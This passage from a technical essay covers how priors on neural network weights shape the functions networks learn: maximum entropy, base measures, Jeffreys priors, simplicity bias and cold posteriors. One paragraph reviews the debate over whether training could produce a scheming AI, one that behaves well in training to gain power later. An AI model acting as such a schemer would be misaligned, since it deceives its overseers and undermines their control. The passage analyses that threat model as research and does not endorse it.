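It is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Now look for the distribution closest to the prior in this sense whose expected training loss equals a chosen value $\ell$. With a multiplier $\beta$ for the loss and $\mu$ for the total probability, the condition at each point is

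$$\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} + 1 + \beta L_n(w) + \mu = 0,$$

which gives

$$q^*(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{-\beta L_n(w)}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

For any other $q$ with the same expected loss, substituting the formula for $q^*$ gives $D(q\,\|\,p) - D(q^*\,\|\,p) = D(q\,\|\,q^*)$. This difference cannot be negative, so $q^*$ minimizes $D(q\,\|\,p)$ at that expected loss.

With $\beta = n$, $q^*$ is the Bayesian posterior, so the posterior is the distribution that departs least from the prior among all those with the same expected loss. Bayes' rule sets $\beta$ to the number of examples, which determines the expected loss, while the maximum-entropy problem instead fixes the expected loss, which determines $\beta$.

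Suppose 1% of the prior probability lies on weights with a loss of 0.1 and 99% on weights with a loss of 0.7. An expected loss of 0.2 requires five sixths of the probability to be on the first group, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 10.3$. Within each group, the weights keep the same relative probabilities they had under the prior, so maximum entropy adds no preference among interpolating solutions beyond the prior's.

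### Entropy depends on the base measure

Suppose all we know about a quantity $u$ is that it lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing entropy makes $u$ uniform, so the probability that $u$ is below 0.5 is 0.5. But someone who describes the same quantity by $v = u^2$ also knows only that $v$ lies between 0 and 1. Making $v$ uniform gives a probability of 0.25 that $u$ is below 0.5, because this happens exactly when $v$ is below 0.25. Both answers come from applying the rule correctly to the same information.

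The source of the disagreement is the integral $-\int p\ln p\,dw$, whose value changes with the coordinates. Jaynes argues that it was never the right extension of entropy to continuous quantities. Starting from a grid of discrete points and making the grid finer leads instead to

$$H_c = -\int p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{m(w)}\,dw,$$

where $m(w)$ describes how densely the points fill each region. This is the base measure, the reference notion of volume. Because $p$ and $m$ change in the same way under a change of coordinates, $H_c$ stays the same. The maximum-entropy solution becomes

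$$p(w) = \frac{m(w)\,e^{\lambda f(w)}}{Z}.$$

With no constraint other than bounds, the maximum-entropy prior is proportional to the base measure $m$. Jaynes concludes that $m$ is, up to a constant, the prior for complete ignorance, and acknowledges that the maximum-entropy principle is incomplete until something determines $m$. The derivations of the Gaussian and Laplace priors took $m$ to be constant in the coordinates of the weights, an assumption that is not in the list of constraints.

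A network's architecture can change this hidden assumption. A linear model $f(x) = wx$ and a two-layer linear network $f(x) = u_2u_1x$ can compute the same functions. In the linear model, fixing the mean of $w^2$ at 1 gives $w$ a standard Gaussian prior. In the network, fixing the means of $u_1^2$ and $u_2^2$ at 1 gives each factor a standard Gaussian prior. The slope $w = u_1u_2$ again has mean zero and a mean square of 1, but its density is now

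$$p(w) = \frac{1}{\pi}K_0(|w|),$$

where $K_0$ is a Bessel function that grows without limit, roughly as $-\ln|w|$, as $w$ approaches zero. The probability of a slope between −0.1 and 0.1 rises from 8% to 22%. The tails are heavier as well, with about 2% of the probability beyond ±3 instead of 0.3%. Nobody stated a preference for slopes near zero. It comes from spreading probability evenly over the factors instead of over their product.

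The choice of units matters in the same way. If $x$ is a distance in meters, a standard Gaussian prior on the slope implies slopes with a typical size of about 1 per meter. Converting the data to kilometers and keeping the same prior makes the typical size about 1 per kilometer, which is a thousand times less steep. A modeller can avoid this by converting $\sigma$ too, but with a default of $\sigma = 1$, what the prior assumes depends on the units of the data.

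Spreading probability evenly over functions would be worse, because it would prevent generalization. The eight strings of three bits can be sorted into two classes in 256 ways. Under a uniform prior on these 256 functions, six labeled strings leave four equally probable functions, and each unseen string is still equally likely to belong to either class. A comment on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with an example from Jaynes. If every sequence of $N$ binary outcomes has equal probability, the probability of the next outcome stays at one half whatever came before. A prior on weights can support generalization only because it is uneven over functions. Maximum entropy therefore separates stated assumptions from incidental structure only relative to a base measure, and for a network, the coordinates, scaling and architecture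 all help determine what that measure implies.

### Ways to choose the base measure

Writing $m$ explicitly shows the dependence but doesn't tell us which $m$ to choose. Jaynes proposed choosing it by symmetry: if a transformation turns one problem into another and our knowledge is the same in both, they should have the same prior. Suppose we know nothing about the scale of a positive quantity $s$, so that multiplying it by any positive constant leaves our knowledge unchanged. Then the density must satisfy $f(s) = a\,f(as)$ for every positive $a$, so it must be proportional to $1/s$.

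This density has infinite total probability, which makes it an "improper" prior. Jaynes's method also leaves part of the prior arbitrary when the group of transformations has fewer parameters than the problem. In a later textbook chapter, *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), Jaynes still called the assignment of priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

ReLU networks have an obvious symmetry to exploit, namely the rescaling of a unit's incoming weight $w$ against its outgoing weight $a$. A prior that respects this symmetry must have a density that depends only on the product $aw$. For positive weights, writing $s = aw$, the total probability is

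$$\int\!\!\int g(aw)\,dw\,da = \int g(s)\,ds\int\frac{da}{a},$$

and the last integral is infinite. So no proper prior has the full rescaling symmetry of the network. The Gaussian prior is proper because it breaks the symmetry, favoring pairs in which $a$ and $w$ are of similar size.

Harold Jeffreys's rule derives the base measure from the likelihood. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(w)}$, where $I(w)$ is the Fisher information matrix, so it assigns more probability to regions where a small change in the parameters has a large effect on the predicted distribution of data. It gives the same probabilities whichever coordinates are used for the parameters. For a coin whose probability of heads is $\theta$, the prior is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$.

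Formal rules for expressing ignorance also give different results for the coin. After a single toss that lands heads, a uniform prior on $\theta$ gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and the Jeffreys prior gives 3/4. Jaynes's symmetry argument gives a prior proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. Under this prior, almost all the weight moves to $\theta = 1$ after that toss, and the posterior remains improper until the coin has landed both heads and tails.

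The Jeffreys prior has a more serious problem in neural networks. In the one-unit ReLU network, the output's derivatives with respect to $w$ and $a$ are $ax$ and $wx$ for positive inputs. Their ratio is the same for every $x$, so the determinant of the information matrix is $a^2w^2 - (aw)^2 = 0$ and the Jeffreys prior is zero everywhere. It is also zero everywhere for any single-output regression network with more weights than training examples, if one computes the matrix from the training inputs. Lee studied smooth logistic hidden units, which do not have the rescaling symmetry, and found that both the Jeffreys prior and a flat prior lead to improper posteriors. The likelihood approaches nonzero constants in some infinite regions of weight space, so the posterior has an infinite integral if the prior does not decrease there. Lee fixes the flat prior by excluding very large weights and nearly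 redundant hidden units. In Lee's analysis this has little effect on the fitted functions, because the excluded functions are numerically indistinguishable from others that remain.

Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, maximize the information an experiment is expected to provide about the parameters, in the limit of infinitely many repetitions. For a single parameter under standard conditions, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, the user has to separate those of interest from the rest, and it is unclear how to do this for a network's weights. Fortuin adds that these methods are often intractable in deep learning because they require the Fisher matrix or a series of increasingly high-dimensional integrals.

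*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2018) drops the limit of infinite data and chooses the prior that maximizes the information expected from the amount of data actually available. This prior usually consists of isolated points. For one toss of a coin, it puts half the probability on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 1$, because the toss then reveals $\theta$ completely and provides one bit. As the number of tosses grows, so does the number of points, and the prior approaches the Jeffreys prior. In models with many parameters that the data barely constrain, the optimal prior puts much of its weight on the edges of the parameter space, which correspond to simpler models. The Jeffreys prior instead puts most of its weight where those parameters have the most volume.

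That property is appealing for overparameterized networks, but the prior depends on the planned experiment and changes with the sample size. The prior for one toss rules out a fair coin, so it cannot account for a second toss with a different result. Finding the optimum also requires searching over distributions on the whole parameter space, which is practical for models with a few parameters but not for networks with millions.

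*Penalising model component complexity* (2014) gives another way to build a prior that does not depend on the coordinates. The modeller chooses a simpler base model and puts an exponential prior on the distance from it, measured through relative entropy. The exponential is the maximum-entropy distribution for a positive quantity with a given mean, so this amounts to applying Jaynes's rule to a distance between models instead of to the weights. The resulting prior depends on which base model the modeller chooses and how far from it they think the truth is likely to be.

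### Objections from MacKay and Gelman

MacKay's 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, calls the results of maximum entropy thought-provoking but does not advocate the method as the way to assign priors. MacKay objects more strongly to using it for inference. Given only that the average score of an unfair die is 2.5, maximum entropy assigns a probability of about 35% to a one, falling to about 5% for a six. It gives the same answer whether the average comes from 20 rolls or 20,000. MacKay would use Bayes' theorem instead.

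*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) answers the charge that maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes' theorem by arguing that it is a special case of Bayesian inference. In this case, the unknown is the set of frequencies, the prior favors frequencies with high entropy, and the constraint can hold exactly or within a tolerance. The 35% therefore depends on a prior that concentrates on the maximum-entropy frequencies.

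The statistician Andrew Gelman's objection concerns the effect a prior has when it is combined with data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the proportion of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the true difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But sex ratios are very stable across populations, with known differences of around half a percentage point or less. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.007 points. The uniform prior in effect treated large differences as plausible, even though it looked neutral.

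In Jaynes's framework, the fault in this example is a missing constraint. The stability of sex ratios is testable information, and Jaynes makes the user responsible for including everything relevant. Fixing the mean square of the difference at $0.1^2$ and maximizing entropy produces exactly the Gaussian that Gelman and colleagues recommend. This remedy is harder to apply to a neural network, because we have no comparable knowledge about individual weights.

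Gelman and colleagues also argue that maximum-entropy and reference priors rely partly on having enough data to overwhelm them, and that complex models often don't have enough. More data cannot remove the prior's influence among parameter values that fit equally well, such as the interpolating solutions of an overparameterized network. Gelman and colleagues agree with Jaynes that a prior should reflect known constraints on the system, but they consider hard constraints too difficult to specify for complex models. They recommend simulating data from the prior and checking whether the data look reasonable. For a network, this means drawing random weights and examining the functions they compute.

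They are also wary of MacKay's alternative of comparing several priors by their evidence. Widening a prior on one well-measured parameter from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000 divides the evidence by about 10 but barely changes the posterior. Comparing basins under one fixed prior largely avoids this problem, because the same factor applies to every basin and cancels from their shares.

### Maximizing weight entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs

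One application of the maximum-entropy principle to neural networks aims to keep many solutions instead of selecting a good one. In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) want uncertainty estimates to be high on inputs unlike the training data. A standard method is to sample several networks that fit the data and measure how much their predictions disagree. They argue that weight decay and narrow Gaussian priors confine the sample to small weights, so the predictions agree too often on unfamiliar inputs.

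Their method, MaxWEnt, looks for a distribution $q$ over weights that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_n(w)] - \lambda H(q).$$

This is the earlier problem of minimizing relative entropy under a loss constraint, with a uniform prior on a bounded weight space and $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Since the exact solution is intractable, the method starts from a trained network and learns only how far each weight can vary around its trained value.

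The solution is simple for linear regression. Let $a_k^2$ be the mean square of input feature $k$ in the training data, and let $\phi_k$ be the standard deviation of its weight. Varying this weight adds $a_k^2\phi_k^2$ to the expected squared error, while the entropy term rewards it with $\lambda\ln\phi_k^2$. The best balance is

$$\phi_k^2 = \frac{\lambda}{a_k^2}.$$

If one feature is typically 100 times smaller than another in the training data, its weight varies 100 times as much. Predictions therefore vary widely on a new input in which that feature is large. In deep networks, the same reasoning applies to hidden units that the training data rarely activate.

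The results depended heavily on the set of distributions over which entropy was maximized. The basic version varies each weight independently. A second version, MaxWEnt-SVD, varies the weights along the principal directions of each layer's activations, which allows more entropy at the same expected loss. De Mathelin and colleagues tested both on a vehicle-counting task with traffic-camera images, where the unfamiliar images came from cameras absent from the training data. They measured the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, for which guessing gives 50%. With a single network, the basic version scored 51% and the second version 92%. Both versions maximize entropy, so the gain came from the choice of distributions, which the maximum-entropy rule does not determine. They also found that training was more stable and results improved when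 they departed from strict entropy maximization by replacing the logarithm in the entropy with a square root.

Ensembles of five MaxWEnt-SVD networks averaged 93% on the same measure across eight standard regression data sets, against 81% for the best competing method, when the data were split so that the unfamiliar inputs lay outside the range of the training data. When the unfamiliar inputs lay in a gap within the training data, the figures were 87% and 69%.

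The wider distributions made predictions on familiar inputs worse. In the first of these two settings, the average negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better) was −0.69 for a standard ensemble and −0.04 for the MaxWEnt-SVD ensemble. Limiting how far the sampled weights could move from their trained values brought the MaxWEnt-SVD ensemble's value down to −0.71. So de Mathelin and colleagues recommend the full distribution for detecting unfamiliar inputs and the restricted one for making predictions. They do not recommend maximizing weight entropy to improve test accuracy, and they take no position on whether it is the best way to choose a prior.

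## How a simple prior on weights favours some functions

A uniform or Gaussian prior on weights makes some functions far more probable than others, even though it contains no explicit preference among functions. This happens because some functions have many more weight settings that compute them. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it computes the parameter-function map. Through this map, a prior on weights gives each function $f$ its prior mass $P(f)$.

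### Counting weight settings in a small network

Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden ReLU units. It outputs 1 if

$$a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(u_1x_1 + v_1x_2 + b_1) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(u_2x_1 + v_2x_2 + b_2)$$

is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Let each of the eight weights be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. That makes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ equally probable weight settings. Only 16 functions take two bits to one bit, and this network can compute all of them.

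| Function | Weight settings | Prior mass |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 4,520 | 68.9% |
| always 1 | 564 | 8.6% |
| $x_1$ (and likewise $x_2$) | 143 each | 2.2% each |
| OR: at least one input is 1 | 141 | 2.1% |
| AND: both inputs are 1 | 123 | 1.9% |
| NAND: not both inputs are 1 | 8 | 0.12% |
| XOR: exactly one input is 1 | 2 | 0.03% |
| XNOR: the inputs are equal | 2 | 0.03% |

The other seven functions have between 127 and 137 settings each.

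The differences come from how many weights a function leaves free. One hidden unit can compute $x_1$ if the other contributes nothing. A unit has 81 possible settings of its four weights, and in 51 of them it contributes nothing, either because its outgoing weight is zero or because its input never rises above zero. Either unit can compute $x_1$, so there are at least $2 \times 51 = 102$ settings for that function. XOR needs both units, one computing $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the other $\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$, and the only freedom left is which unit computes which.

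Some of the unevenness is specific to this design. "Always 0" is so common partly because a sum of exactly zero counts as output 0. NAND is AND with the output flipped, but far fewer settings produce it because the output has no bias term, so a single unit cannot compute it.

Now suppose the training set contains three of the four possible inputs: (0, 0) with output 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) with output 1. Only OR and XOR fit these examples, and they differ on (1, 1). Guess and check returns OR with probability 141/143 (98.6%), even though the prior on weights was uniform.

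### Random networks favor compressible functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues made the same kind of count by sampling a larger network, with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions, and the network can compute nearly all of them. They tried up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded how often each function appeared. Switching between Gaussian and uniform priors of several widths hardly changed the results.

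When they ranked the functions by frequency, the function of rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The most common function therefore appears in about 1% of random networks. If the formula holds down to the last rank, prior probability varies by about 39 orders of magnitude across functions. This range is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples are too few to measure probabilities much below $10^{-10}$.

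To measure complexity, they wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and applied the Lempel-Ziv method, which compresses a string by building a dictionary of its patterns. A repetitive string needs a small dictionary, so it has low complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity on this measure. Probability also correlated with other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function.

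An argument from information theory explains why common functions should be compressible. Anyone who knows the architecture and the prior can list all the functions in order of probability and give the common ones short codes. A function with probability 1/1,024 then needs a code of about ten bits. So a function with high prior mass always has a short description, as long as the architecture and the prior are themselves easy to describe. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use has the form

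$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The true Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, which is why they need a substitute such as Lempel-Ziv. The bound rules out complex functions with high prior mass. It doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common, nor that a given network has any bias at all.

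### Weakening the bias in a tanh network

A correlation between simplicity and prior mass does not show that the bias towards simple functions makes networks generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies could not change this bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. They varied the bias by using tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, instead of ReLU units. When the weights of a deep tanh network have a large enough variance, the network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

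They used a 10-layer tanh network on the same seven-input problem and raised the standard deviation of the weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8. This weakened the bias toward simple functions, but the bias barely changed in a ReLU network. They then trained the tanh networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ generalized much worse. They tended to learn functions more complex than the target, whereas networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ tended to learn simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

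Mingard and colleagues estimate that at $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions still had about $10^{25}$ times the average prior mass. A random network was nevertheless unlikely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function's prior mass falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. They found roughly this at $\sigma_w = 1$. If prior mass instead falls as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total mass at complexity $K$ grows as $2^{0.1K}$, so functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as probable.

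Larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, so the drop in test accuracy could have had another cause. But when Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior over complexity by the probability that functions of that complexity fit the training set, the result captured the main differences between the two kinds of trained network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using larger initial weights or more layers in tanh networks again made random functions more complex and raised test error. These networks were too large for the same calculation, so the evidence there is less direct. The study is also meant to explain only why overparameterized networks generalize at all, not why one good architecture outperforms another.

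The difference between counting functions and counting weights is also central to a dispute about deceptive AI systems. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses whether training might produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to the "counting argument", a wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while non-schemers need fairly specific goals, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version that does not make probabilities proportional to a count. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalize. For a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems, they calculate that about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data. Almost all of these give wrong answers on other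 problems, yet trained networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. According to replies to their post, the error is in counting functions, since simpler functions have more weight settings. In the small Boolean network, after three examples, counting functions gives OR a probability of 50%, while counting weights gives 98.6%. The addition example therefore refutes a count over functions, but it does not show what a count over weights would imply about scheming, and nobody in the exchange did that count. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 forum post, makes the related point that "random" has no definite meaning until one specifies the sampling process.

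### The bias depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested whether all networks are biased towards simple functions. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways. The first measure used Lempel-Ziv compression. The other two broke each function into waves or polynomials, and counted it as complex if it relied on high frequencies or high-order terms. The three measures agreed closely.

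Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Two standard components lowered complexity, namely residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised it. Adding units to each layer had no effect on complexity, even though a wider network can represent more functions.

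Teney and colleagues also built a network without a preference for low frequencies, by making its weights the coefficients of a fixed set of sine waves. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it generalized too poorly to be of practical use. So neither a large number of weights nor a featureless prior is enough to produce simple functions.

Similar effects appeared in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. Teney and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights and had the model generate 100 tokens (units of text) from each. The sequences were relatively compressible. Replacing the model's standard activation function with ReLU made them more compressible, while tanh and sine made them less compressible. This suggests that transformers get their bias from the same components as simpler networks, but because the models were untrained,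 the experiment provides little evidence about what a large language model learns.

### Why a narrow target needs few examples

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess and check generalizes well if the target function has enough prior mass. They assume that some "teacher" network labels every input correctly. Let $p$ be the prior mass of the teacher's function.

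Guess and check could draw its list of random networks before seeing the data. On average, a fraction $p$ of them compute the teacher's function, which fits any training set, so the search usually stops within a small multiple of $1/p$ draws. In effect, it chooses from a list of about $1/p$ candidates drawn independently of the data.

Consider a candidate that gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more of all inputs. The probability that it fits $N$ independent training examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. With about $1/p$ candidates, the probability that any bad one fits is therefore at most about

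$$\frac{1}{p}\,e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

This falls below a chosen failure probability $\delta$ once $N$ exceeds $[\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)]/\varepsilon$. The exact stopping point does depend on the data, and allowing for this changes only the smaller term. The theorem states that the error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N > \frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

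For example, if $p = 10^{-100}$ and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, about 4,800 examples are enough, even though guess and check might need $10^{100}$ draws to find a solution. The number of examples depends on $p$ only through its logarithm, while the computing time can grow with $1/p$.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had applied an older bound of this kind, PAC-Bayes, which limits the average error of the networks that fit the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound holds for a single randomly drawn network, so it also implies that only a small share of the fitting networks, measured by prior mass, generalize badly.

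It remains to show that $p$ is not too small. Suppose every weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability, and the teacher has the same depth as the network but fewer units per layer. The network computes the teacher's function whenever some of its units have the same weights as the teacher's units and zero weights on connections from all other units. Those other units can have any incoming weights. If matching the teacher fixes $k$ weights, then $p$ is at least $Q^{-k}$, so $\ln(1/p)$ is at most $k\ln Q$.

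A middle layer with 1,000 units that receives input from another 1,000 has 1,001,000 weights and biases. If the teacher has 10 units in each of these layers, copying it fixes only 10,010 of them. If every unit also has an adjustable scale factor, copying the teacher fixes only about 2,100 parameters in this layer, because setting a unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off completely. The number of examples needed then depends mainly on the size of the teacher and less on the width of the network.

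The theorem assumes a teacher that makes no mistakes, and nobody knows how small such a teacher could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backward from the test error of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet data set. Their bound would match an error of 25% if there were a teacher with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters, but they could not check whether one exists. Their main result also requires that each weight can take only a finite number of values. For continuous weights, they covered only networks with one hidden layer, and had to assume that the training inputs stay some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. Like the volume hypothesis, the theorem directly covers only guess and check, not SGD.

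*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes two of these restrictions. With continuous weights, the probability of copying a teacher exactly is zero, so the counting argument fails. Madhow and Wang instead show that a region of weights around each copy computes nearly the same function, provided small changes in one layer do not grow too much in later ones. For a target network of width $w$ and depth $d$ inside a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $wdWD$, whereas the number of weights grows as $W^2D$.

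They also allow some training labels to be wrong. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the target network so that it fits the wrong labels while changing few other predictions. The enlarged network is still small enough to have substantial prior mass. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly $W\eta$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

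### When the favored functions are the wrong ones

These results use different definitions of simplicity. For Valle Pérez and colleagues, a simple function has a compressible list of outputs; for Teney and colleagues, it may also be one with low frequencies; and for Buzaglo and colleagues, it is one that a narrow network can compute. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers often choose such measures because they are concrete and computable, without claiming they are the only possible definitions. Belrose and Pope warn that a definition can be circular. If "simple" means having a short code, and the code gives short descriptions to likely functions, then "simple functions are likely" is true by definition. Lempel-Ziv complexity avoids this problem because its definition does not refer to the network.

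The definitions can also conflict. The parity function, which tests whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, can be written in one line of code. But flipping any single input bit changes its output, so by frequency it is as complex as a Boolean function can be. XOR is parity for two bits, and only two weight settings in the small network produced it. If XOR were the correct function there, guess and check would give the wrong answer for (1, 1) 98.6% of the time.

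Teney and colleagues observed this kind of failure in trained networks. The task was to add several integers and decide whether the remainder after division by $M$ was at most $M/2$. ReLU networks generalized when $M$ was 10. When $M$ was 7 or 4, which makes the answer alternate more rapidly, they could still fit the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other kinds of units solved all three versions after the researchers scaled up the signals entering those units, which shifts the bias toward complex functions. Others failed at every scale, so matching the target's overall complexity is not enough. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a related problem in transformers. Their bias toward simple functions is so strong that researchers could construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn from.

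A simple function can also be wrong because the training data contain a shortcut. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed a colored band beside images of handwritten digits, so that both the color and the digit predicted the label. Networks biased toward low complexity relied on the color. Those biased toward intermediate complexity relied most on the digit, and those biased toward higher complexity relied on it less. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has resisted decades of work probably depends on a shortcut. It proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts, because a solution that a low-capacity network can find is suspect.

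The value of a simplicity bias therefore depends on the task. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a result of simplicity bias, not an independent explanation of generalization. The architecture and the prior set each function's prior mass regardless of the target, which determines which functions generalize well. In the small Boolean network, the volume hypothesis is true if the correct function is OR and false if it is XOR, although the weights, the prior and the three training examples are identical.

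## What happens when the prior on weights is changed

The most direct test of a prior is to replace it and see whether the network's predictions change. Most such experiments use Bayesian neural networks, which predict by averaging the outputs of many weight settings sampled from the posterior. A new prior can change the functions these samples compute, or it can shift the weights to other settings that compute the same functions.

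### The cold-posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that samples from the posterior predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left[p(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\right]^{1/T}.$$

This "cold" posterior counts every training example $1/T$ times and multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by $T$. The two changes cancel in the L2 coefficient $\lambda = 1/(n\sigma^2)$, so cooling concentrates probability around the posterior's peaks without moving them.

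Cooling also makes the width of a basin matter less. In the two-basin example with a prior standard deviation of 2, the odds of the wide basin B against the narrow basin A become $10\,e^{-1/T}$, so B holds 79% of the probability at $T = 1$ and less than 0.1% at $T = 0.1$. If cooling improves predictions, the ordinary posterior does not balance density and volume in the best way for prediction. But cooling also narrows the spread within each basin, so an improvement alone does not show which change caused it.

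Wenzel and colleagues tested a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews, both with a standard Gaussian prior. The image classifier did best at temperatures below 0.1, and even at $T = 0.0001$ its averaged predictions beat those of a single SGD network. The text classifier did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

They first checked whether inaccurate sampling was to blame. They generated artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, for which $T = 1$ must be optimal, and their sampler found that it was. They then examined the prior. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from the standard Gaussian assigned high probability to the same few classes for almost every image, which is not a sensible belief about image classifiers. But the best temperature stayed well below 1 at every prior variance they tried, and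 this effect grew as they made networks wider or deeper. They concluded that the experiments pointed to the prior as a cause, possibly along with others.

### Data augmentation produces much of the effect

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled similar networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which computes every gradient from the full training set and accepts or rejects each proposed sample so that the samples converge to the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data with SGD. At $T = 1$, averaging the samples' predictions gave 89.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 SGD networks and 83.4% for a single SGD network. On IMDB, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tested.

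These runs used no data augmentation. To find out whether that explained the difference, Izmailov and colleagues ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using two ways of normalizing the signals inside the network:

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
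| batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helped only with data augmentation. A plausible reason is that the network trains on many altered versions of each image, but each image counts only once in the likelihood, so the posterior is wider than the amount of data warrants. The problem would then be in the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues had considered this explanation but described their own test of it as slightly inconclusive.

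Later work found that the prior can still contribute to the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation means selecting images whose labels are unambiguous, and according to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) it explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely. Either a poor prior or a poor likelihood can cause underfitting, so the effect alone is weak evidence against a prior.

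### Changing the width and shape of the prior

Izmailov and colleagues also tested Gaussian priors with different variances. Very small variances reduced accuracy, but the results hardly changed over a wide range of larger ones, and every variance they tried beat SGD. On IMDB, they compared three shapes of prior with equal or similar variances. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. They concluded that the architecture matters far more than the details of the prior on weights.

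For most weights, the standard deviation across posterior samples was close to the prior's, so widening the prior spreads them out but barely changes accuracy. In the image classifier, this is partly because normalization rescales the signals, so multiplying the preceding layer's weights by a constant has little effect on the output. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that it is also because wide priors favor very confident classifiers, and once the output probabilities are close to 0 or 1, widening the prior further has little effect.

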